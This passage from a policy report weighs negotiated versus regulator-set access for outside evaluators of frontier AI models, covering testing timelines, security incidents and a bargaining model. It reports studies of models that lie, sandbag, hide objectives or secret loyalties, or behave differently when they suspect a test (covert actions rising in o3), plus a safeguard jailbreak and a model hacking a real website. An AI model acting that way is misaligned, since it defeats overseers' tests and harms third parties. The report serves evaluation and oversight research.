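On Mistral, an auditor with token probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.883, and an auditor with access to one hidden layer and 180 transcripts scored 0.884. The auditor could therefore give up the hidden layer in return for about 17 times as many transcripts. On Gemma, it would need roughly 30 times as many. On Qwen, extra transcripts did not make up for the missing layer within the range tested, because 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer scored far lower than 100 with one.

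All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question after the user announced a harmful purpose. In another, under similar pressure, it chose a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gave. In the third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the maximum number of transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

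More access sometimes made the result worse. On the multiple-choice lies, probes for Llama scored 0.57 with token probabilities and 0.49 with every hidden layer, and probes for Mistral fell from 0.56 to 0.47. The researchers suspect that the probes overfit, learning features peculiar to their training examples. The token probabilities were reduced to eight numbers summarizing the model's general confidence, while each hidden layer supplied 256 numbers, some of which may have reflected the explicit order to deceive. A probe that relied on those would fail without the order. More transcripts could also make the result worse, presumably for the same reason.

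Deeper access did help with some unfamiliar lies. When Qwen denied knowing something, the score rose from 0.63 with the reply text to 0.87 with full access. An evaluator testing a new model will rarely have labelled examples of that model's spontaneous lies, so the scores for unfamiliar lies are a better guide to practice than the 0.99 score.

The study can guide access terms only loosely. The classifiers are tiny, and the language models' lies come from a benchmark in which most of the training lies were produced on request. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training data or internal documents, and their auditors could not choose new queries based on earlier answers. The study's measure of computing covers only the probe, not the tokens an evaluator uses to run the model. Token use made a large difference in the UK institute's hacking tests. None of the three audits measured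 a dangerous capability.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective that the researchers had hidden in a language model. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team limited to an ordinary programming interface did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the outcome alone cannot show which mattered more, though it is often taken as support for white-box access.

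Later experiments partly support this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that underperform on purpose. Probes of the models' internals detected this better than black-box methods did, but also raised false alarms. Training the models further exposed the behaviour best. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box auditors found nothing unless they already knew whom the model secretly favoured.

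The largest of these experiments, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. It combined two methods of implanting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per attempt.

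The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools that used a second model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools helped less, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they did best. One white-box tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

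A customer's access may not be enough to get these results. The most successful tool gave the model raw text to continue, without the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Of the other two, one made the model write the user's next message and the other made it begin its reply with words the agent had chosen. None of these tools exposes the model's internals, but ordinary chat products generally don't allow them, so an evaluator may have to ask for them. An access agreement that specified only "black-box" access could easily leave them out.

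The agent may also have used the white-box tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent, which neglected them, failed to pick out the useful signals, or drew the wrong conclusions. A skilled human team might do better. The results do not contradict the 2025 game, because no one in this experiment had the training data, but they weaken the assumption that an evaluator with deeper access will necessarily find more.

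### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, begins its argument with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could pass a black-box test and misbehave after release.

Apollo cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's reasoning before it acted. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model's belief about being tested therefore affected its behavior. An evaluator with standard black-box access could not have run the experiment, because it cannot rewrite a model's reasoning.

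Reading the reasoning may not be enough either, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model voiced its suspicion. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

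Apollo therefore wants evaluators to receive, at a minimum:

- the raw chain of thought
- the ability to fine-tune the model
- versions with reduced safeguards
- intermediate activations

If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, they should get the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

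The o3 experiment is good evidence that evaluators need to edit a model's reasoning, but they can do that without seeing weights or activations. The case for access to activations depends on the tools that interpret them. Goyal and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues found that such tools can fail outside the conditions that suit them. Nobody knows how often Mythos Preview recognised a test, so the 6.5% could be too high or too low. Anthropic's own staff produced the Mythos results, and outsiders would need comparable skill as well as comparable access. Still, if a model can hide its suspicions from its written reasoning, an evaluator without activations has few other ways to detect them.

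If the minimum term is equal access for insiders and outsiders, a developer that did no white-box testing of its own would not have to give outsiders white-box access. The list of minimum access would cover part of this gap, but it would also require that access for some evaluations that don't need it.

### What deeper access puts at risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that Google supported, rates the security risks of different kinds of access. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows most of the paper's ratings, with a dash where it gives none.

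| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
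| Evaluation results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. This category includes both fine-tuning, which Apollo lists among its minimum terms, and direct changes to the weights. An evaluator that fine-tunes a separate copy through the developer's interface presumably poses much less danger than one that can alter the original.

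Queries also carry a security risk, because someone who collects enough of a model's replies can train a cheaper imitation on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. A developer that offers an evaluator more queries in place of deeper access therefore swaps one security risk for another. The 3,000 transcripts in the lie-detection audit would probably be little use to an imitator, but large capability tests can generate far more text.

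The ratings are judgements, which the researchers call indicative. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and that most of their real-world examples do not involve evaluators. The closest case dates from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. Developers already run this kind of risk with their own staff, and outside evaluators add to it.

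### METR's two security incidents

Evaluators with access to unreleased models are attractive targets for hackers. METR (2026) described two incidents in a post on 31 August. In one, which began in March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in an AI-written app silently disabled the check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

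METR was slow to notice that an attacker was using its stolen key, partly because its access terms were generous. The developer had supplied free credits, so there was no bill to attract attention, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages from testing unreleased models. The stolen key worked only for public models, so the attacker gained free computing but no secrets. A key to an unreleased model, or to one without safeguards, would have been much more dangerous.

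In May, METR was tipped off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, and sent staff deceptive messages. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished results, and the database contained some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. An independent security researcher reported the bug. The hackers had probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

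METR responded to the attack by shutting down nearly all its public services and cutting off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out the attack's scope. An evaluator with only a week or so to test a model could lose much of that time to such a shutdown. METR has since hired a security lead and paid for more outside help, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. It can probably afford this, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A small university group could not easily afford the same measures.

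Confidentiality also takes up the time and attention of an evaluator's staff. METR gives new employees one-to-one training that includes mock questioning. Staff have to remember that a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen can reveal a secret, and that saying they don't have access to one model can reveal, by elimination, that they have access to another. METR allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model. This limits leaks but leaves fewer colleagues to catch mistakes.

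Some security failures harm people outside the agreement. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of hacking exercises that the evaluator Irregular ran on OpenAI's models. Irregular meant to isolate the exercises from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. One fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Tighter limits on access to the model's internals would not have prevented this.

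### Safeguards and their side effects

Developers can offer deep access without handing over the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis but not copy the model's parameters. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computer hardware, can help prevent copying. In March 2025, they considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. Evaluators have since worked on OpenAI's premises and devices, and they still found several weaknesses in its monitoring system.

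Hurel and colleagues recommend many other safeguards, including credentials that expire automatically, a duty to report breaches, and a check on the evaluator's own security before it receives access. These measures do little harm to the evaluation. Automatic expiry and regular reviews of who still has access are especially worthwhile, because stolen or forgotten credentials make almost every other risk worse.

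Other safeguards can weaken the evaluation. If a developer logs and reviews an evaluator's sessions, it may spot an attempt at theft, but it also learns what the evaluator is testing and how. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would need the evaluator's permission to log and review sessions. Hurel and colleagues also suggest interfaces that work only for a defined task. With such an interface, an evaluator that noticed something unexpected would have to ask the developer for permission to investigate it.

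### One fixed depth or a trade

A regulator that set one depth of access for every evaluation would choose the wrong depth for many of them. Requiring white-box access throughout would make a fairness audit only slightly more accurate while raising the developer's risk of theft and exposure. But an auditor guaranteed only outputs might do no better than guess when looking for substituted answers. Setting a separate depth for each task would help, though the right depth could still vary between models. Reply text alone revealed much more on Gemma than on Mistral, a model of similar size, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

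Negotiation lets the parties fit the access to the task, but the evaluator has to know which trades are worth making. Only someone with full access and known correct answers can work out which combinations of terms produce equally good evaluations. For an unreleased model, that is usually the developer. The evaluator may have to decide whether 3,000 extra transcripts make up for not having access to a hidden layer, without knowing whether the model resembles Mistral or Qwen.

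Whoever negotiates access also has to be able to refuse a bad trade. Developers will often prefer to offer computing, which costs them money, over deeper access to the model, which may expose their secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI was generous with computing, which helped the investigators get through the transcripts. But they could not query the main model, so no amount of computing would have let them reproduce its behaviour. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back will find it hard to refuse such an offer.

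Apollo's proposal for equal access would shift some of this burden to the developer. The developer could still offer a substitute, but would have to show that it worked as well. It could run experiments like those of Goyal and colleagues, since it has the necessary access. A regulator could impose this duty without choosing a depth of access itself, although someone independent would have to check the developer's experiments.

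Any legal right to deep access would also need security conditions, because the same access is safer with some evaluators than with others. Strict conditions would protect developers but favour large, well-funded evaluators, in a field that already has few evaluators. In a negotiation, a developer can accept a smaller evaluator and reduce the risk by having it work on site or in a secure enclave. But the developer can also cite security to reject an evaluator it wants to avoid for other reasons, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the security concern was real.

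## Which approach gets evaluators started sooner and gives them more time?

An arrangement's speed depends on how long the parties take to agree on terms, how many working days the evaluator then has with the model before release, and how long it takes to revise the terms when the technology changes. A rule that guarantees 20 business days of testing does not help the parties reach a contract.

### How long evaluators have had

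The table below lists the testing periods that developers or evaluators have documented since 2024. The entries up to April 2026 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The entries for Claude Opus 4.6 match the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

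The later entries come mainly from two Anthropic documents, both titled *System Card* (2026). One covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with stronger and weaker safeguards, and the other covers their 5.1 successors. The last row is based on a Financial Times story, as reported in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

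| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About two and a half months before launch, on changing snapshots |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 6 days and 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
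| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | About a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
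| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
| Claude Fable 5 (safeguards) | June 2026 | UK institute | A few hours plus about two days, continuing after release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK institute | None before release |

Most of these periods are two weeks or less, well short of the EU Code's 20 business days. The figures aren't all comparable, because some measure access and others measure active work. OpenAI's system card also lists 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reports three weeks; these agree if OpenAI counted working days. Negotiation can produce a long access period, though it rarely has. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and shared preliminary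 results on 1 August.

An imminent release does not explain every short evaluation period either. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the model.

Many evaluations have no published duration. METR lists what OpenAI supplied for testing GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no dates. The table also has no confirmed period for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, though the UK institute tested both, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The missing cases could bias the sample in either direction, since an evaluator may mention a short period to explain a weak result, while a developer may advertise a long one. METR also accounts for seven of the 17 rows, so the table reflects its engagements more than those of smaller evaluators.

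Evaluators have not reliably received more time after working with the same developer repeatedly. The UK institute had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The tests differed, so these periods don't establish a clear trend, but they give little support to the idea that developers gradually allow more time as they come to trust an evaluator.

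### What a few more days can find

The institute's work on Fable 5 shows what extra time can add. Within a few hours, its testers had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. With about two more days, they extended it to agents that sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet complete long attacks reliably when Anthropic released the model, and they called their results interim findings from a "compressed testing window".

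Anthropic expected these safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so a test of two days and a few hours could barely check whether they would. Another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, needed five days just to adapt one jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards.

Evaluators may also need time to retest after a developer fixes a problem. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but the UK institute could not properly verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If testing ends with the first set of findings, the public has to rely on the developer's word that the fix worked.

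Preparation can make up for some lost time. With one week of access to Opus 4.6, CAISI and other US government partners ran hundreds of hacking challenges, used tens of millions of tokens and found new vulnerabilities in real software. An evaluator can do a lot in a week if it has a large set of tests ready, but it may have barely started if it has to design new ones.

Information from the developer also helps. When METR assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and used its 10 business days of model access for a few supplementary tests. This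 made good use of a short period but made METR more dependent on what Anthropic told it.

### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour weak evidence. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In the summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo warned readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

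After its three working days, the UK institute reported finding no attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage AI safety research. In its tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. The institute warned that this awareness complicated its results. The other evaluator had run into the same difficulty and thought its own results were too weak to support any conclusion.

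Apollo did not say how long the missing experiments would have taken, so a 20-day minimum might not have been enough. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo later assessed Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. So such awareness does not always prevent an assessment, and Apollo's methods may have improved in the meantime.

The refusal also did not delay the release. A rule guaranteeing only a period of access would not have changed this, because a developer can give an evaluator every required day of access and still not get an assessment. Lawmakers who want a result before release would have to require one and decide what happens when a competent evaluator says it cannot reach a conclusion.

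### How long does it take to agree terms?

The few negotiations with known dates vary widely in length. METR and Redwood Research agreed terms for the Hugging Face investigation one day after METR published its ideas about how such investigations should work. Both sides had an urgent reason to settle, and METR already knew OpenAI well. OpenAI took nine weeks to go from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access to its four November agreements, and the scope of a second METR assessment was still undecided at that point.

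Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to reduce the time developers and evaluators spend negotiating. This seems right for clauses that appear in every contract, such as confidentiality and data handling. Standards would help less with scope, which depends on the model and the question. Legal powers have not yet proved faster than negotiation, since the European Commission has shown no public sign of using its powers to evaluate a model.

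### One release under both approaches

Suppose a developer has a final checkpoint ready on Monday 1 March 2027 and plans to release the model on Monday 15 March. An evaluator that can start at once has 10 business days before the release. Suppose also that a first contract takes three weeks to negotiate, which falls between the two cases above. The table counts public holidays as business days, including Good Friday on 26 March and Easter Monday on 29 March.

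| Arrangement | Testing starts | Release | Business days of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms already in place, no minimum | 1 March | 15 March | 10 |
| Terms already in place, 20-day minimum on the final checkpoint | 1 March | 29 March | 20 |
| Terms already in place, 20-day minimum that allows an earlier checkpoint | 15 February | 15 March | 20, of which at most 10 on the final checkpoint |
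| First contract, talks begin 1 March, no minimum | 22 March | 15 March | 0 |
| First contract, talks begin 1 March, 20-day minimum on the final checkpoint | 22 March | 19 April | 20 |

"Terms already in place" could mean a complete set of regulator-set terms or a standing agreement, which is a contract that covers a series of future evaluations. The starting date is the same under either. A standing agreement has to be negotiated once, but the parties can do that when no release is pending. A regulator's terms would also cover an evaluator that had never worked with the developer, although the developer would still need time to check the evaluator's security and set up its accounts.

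When the release date is fixed and there is no minimum testing period, each day of negotiation after the checkpoint is ready shortens the evaluator's testing time. The developer loses nothing by negotiating slowly, and the evaluator may accept poor terms just to get started. With a minimum period, slow talks postpone the release, so the developer has a reason to avoid delay. This effect on bargaining may matter as much as the extra days of testing. A deadline for the talks, which telecommunications law has used, would also discourage delay.

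The developer could also start negotiating earlier. To finish a three-week negotiation by 1 March, it would have to begin on 8 February. If it first held a 20-business-day public call for evaluators, as in the Code's example, it would have to open the call on 11 January, seven weeks before the checkpoint was ready. This is manageable for a company that plans its releases months ahead, but hard for one that decides late which checkpoint to release.

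A two-week delay matters when models are released this often. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, roughly six weeks apart. A small evaluator that spent twenty business days testing each of these models would be occupied for four of every six weeks and could do little else. Developers would therefore have good reason to move testing onto earlier checkpoints.

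Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator tests a version quite different from the released one. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 supports this concern. Some checkpoints did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work, so an evaluation of one early checkpoint could miss a capability that the released model has.

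The better compromise is probably to design and debug the tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the released model. In the example, this approach would keep the release on 15 March. But a rule would have to reserve some of the 20 days for the final checkpoint. Otherwise, a developer could comply without giving the evaluator access to the model it was about to release.

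### Revising rules and contracts

Contracts can change within weeks. Between June and November 2026, OpenAI went from approving METR's reports to redacting them. Anthropic gave METR much more information about Mythos 5.1 than it had given about Mythos 5 less than three months earlier.

Access can shrink just as quickly. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 before its release in June. According to the Financial Times, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute but let similar US organisations test it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the decision caused concern in the British government. The institute is a well-funded public body with a record of finding serious weaknesses, yet it could not count on access to the next model.

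Rules take longer to put in place than negotiated terms. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, and Illinois's mandatory audits begin about 18 months after that bill became law. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department about six months to write its requirements. Amending an existing rule may be quicker, especially if the legislature has left the details to an agency. Even so, OpenAI changed its terms with METR several times in about six months.

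The 20-day figure, which dates from July 2025, illustrates the problem. The following month, METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes about half the time, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Less than a year later, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider any of these later estimates robust. Still, longer tasks generally take more time to write, run and check, so 20 days may become too short. AI agents can also speed up the evaluator's work, which could reduce the time needed. A regulator would need a way to adjust the number without returning to the legislature.

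Laws are slow to change, which helps evaluators because a developer cannot withdraw a legal right between one model and the next. Law is therefore better for terms that developers might be tempted to take back, and negotiation is better for terms that need frequent improvement. A minimum testing period is mostly a matter for law, even if the number of days needs occasional review.

### Testing outside the release calendar

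Both approaches have problems because so much testing happens in the last weeks before a release. Evaluators could instead follow a model throughout its training, or review all of a developer's models at regular intervals, as METR has begun to do.

This would also cover models that never reach the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed two models it had no plans to release, so a minimum period before release would never begin for them. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before deployment, and Apollo has called for outside assessments of training runs. Some questions also can't be answered just by testing for longer. METR wants to know whether models are learning to hide misbehaviour from the systems that monitor them, and it thinks traditional testing before release cannot establish this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

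Periodic reviews give evaluators time to disagree in detail, but their findings can arrive after the model is released. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 five weeks after the model's release. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Opus 4.6 had been available for three months by then, so the criticism could improve Anthropic's next report but could not affect the decision to release the model.

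Continuous assessment comes closer to resolving the conflict, because an evaluator that already knows the model and has its tests running needs less time at the end. But it requires a lasting agreement and a lot of staff time. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo, for example, occupies six people for four months. Some checks also cannot start early. The final safeguards may not exist until days before launch, as with Fable 5, and a late fix needs its own test, as with GPT-5.5. Even an evaluator that had followed the model for months would need a guaranteed period with the version about to launch.

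## Which approach is easier for a developer to game?

A developer that negotiates its own access terms has little need to game them, because it can bargain for weak ones. A developer under regulator-set terms cannot do this, but it may still follow the rules while giving the evaluator much less access than the regulator intended. Which approach is easier to game therefore depends on how much bargaining power developers have and how easily outsiders can detect evasion.

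### A simple model of the bargaining

Let a be the depth of access, from 0 (what any customer gets) to 1 (everything an employee could see). An outside evaluation gives the developer credibility worth B and costs it c × a, so if c = 10, a depth of 0.1 costs 1. A developer that refuses an evaluation pays a penalty P, such as a fine. The evaluator values the access at a and gets nothing without a deal.

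The mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers will settle where the product of their gains is largest. Each side's gain is the difference between what it gets from the deal and what it would have without one. The evaluator's gain is a. The developer gets B − ca from a deal and −P from refusing, so its gain is B − ca + P. The product is:

a(B − ca + P)

This is zero when a = 0, and zero again when a = (B + P)/c, the greatest depth the developer would accept. The curve between these points is symmetrical, so its peak is halfway:

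a = (B + P)/2c

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that two parties who take turns making offers reach nearly the same result if each refusal carries a very small risk that the talks will collapse.

The table applies the formula with B = 4 and c = 10. These numbers are illustrative, and in the model, B does not depend on how deep the access is.

| Situation | Developer's payoff without this deal | Greatest depth it would accept | Agreed depth |
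|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no rival evaluator | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 6, no rival | −6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No penalty, a rival accepts 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Penalty of 6, but hiring the rival at 0.1 satisfies the law | 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| No penalty, no evaluator may accept less than 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | No deal |
| Penalty of 6, no evaluator may accept less than 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no penalty, the developer would accept any depth up to 0.4, where its loss from the evaluation equals its gain in credibility. The two sides settle at half that depth, 0.2. A penalty of 6 raises the agreed depth to 0.5. At this depth the developer loses 5 from the evaluation and gains 4, so it would rather have no evaluation, but it prefers a net loss of 1 to the penalty of 6.

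If there is no penalty and a rival evaluator will accept a depth of 0.1, the developer can hire the rival and gain 4 − 1 = 3. The first evaluator must now offer the developer a deal worth more than 3. The product becomes a(4 − 10a − 3), or a(1 − 10a), which is largest at a = 0.05, so the first evaluator gets a quarter of the access it would have had without the rival.

In Binmore and colleagues' model of face-to-face bargaining, by contrast, an outside offer matters only if it is worth more than the deal the party would have reached anyway, and then the other side need only match it. The developer would have got 2 from a deal at 0.2, which is less than the rival offers, so the first evaluator would have to match the rival at 0.1. Under either method, the rival's offer cuts the first evaluator's access by at least half.

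Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the White House Accord, warns that in practice careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly. The Accord's signatories must hire an auditor by the end of December but can choose anyone they like. As the fourth row shows, even a heavy penalty for having no auditor would not help if a lenient auditor satisfied the law.

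A minimum depth that applies to every evaluator removes the rival's advantage. But a minimum of 0.5 leaves the developer worse off by 1, so it would refuse the evaluation unless the penalty for refusing were more than 1. A demanding voluntary standard could therefore lead to fewer evaluations.

The timing of the penalty also matters. In the approach that Binmore and colleagues describe, the outcome depends on how each side fares while the talks are deadlocked. A fine that the developer pays only if it abandons the talks for good gives it little reason to concede more, since it can avoid the fine by continuing to talk. A daily fine, or a ban on releasing the model until the evaluation is complete, puts pressure on the developer throughout the talks.

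Impatience also weakens a bargainer. If delay reduces the value of a deal three times as fast for the evaluator as for the developer, the agreed depth in the first row falls from 0.2 to 0.1. An evaluator could announce that it will never accept less than 0.5, but the developer may doubt that it would walk away. A legal minimum is more credible because the evaluator cannot waive it.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

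METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is a useful test of negotiated access because METR described the pressures it was under as well as its terms. The four participating companies could redact their own non-public information and withdraw silently, but they could not veto the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

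A company that can exit silently faces almost no penalty for withdrawing, because it suffers no public embarrassment. The model implies that an evaluator in this position will have to make concessions, and METR acknowledges that it made some, though it stands by its conclusions. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and says this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. For example, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. The companies removed several details that supported its main claims, and METR did not flag each removal. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

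The basic formula leaves out the evaluator's dependence on future invitations, because it assumes that an evaluator loses nothing by refusing a deal. Suppose instead that an evaluator that refuses loses future invitations worth 0.1. Its gain from signing becomes a + 0.1, and the bargain with no penalty and no rival falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

Other features of the pilot fit the model less well. The companies shared their most capable internal models and gave up the right of approval that some earlier agreements had included. For instance, when METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk in October 2025, its non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review the report before publication. Anthropic made no changes, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under the model, with a constant B and almost no penalty, the companies have no reason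 to offer better terms in 2026.

One possible explanation is that deeper access makes an evaluation more credible. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the depth of access and breadth of analysis let it draw conclusions about risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. If each unit of depth adds 5 to the developer's credibility, the developer's net loss per unit falls from 10 to 5, and the negotiated depth rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But the developer gains this credibility only if readers can tell a deep evaluation from a shallow one. Publishing the access terms could therefore strengthen evaluators' bargaining position even if no regulator set any of them.

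A single report cannot confirm or refute the model, and this one is an even weaker test because companies could leave without readers being told. Readers know which four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth left after seeing its private findings.

### The Gujarat experiment on choosing and paying auditors

The bargaining model covers only access, but an evaluator that wants repeat business may also write a softer report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996.

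The plants hired and paid their own auditors, who competed hard on price. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements, even though the system had strict formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

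The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing system. For the treatment group, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
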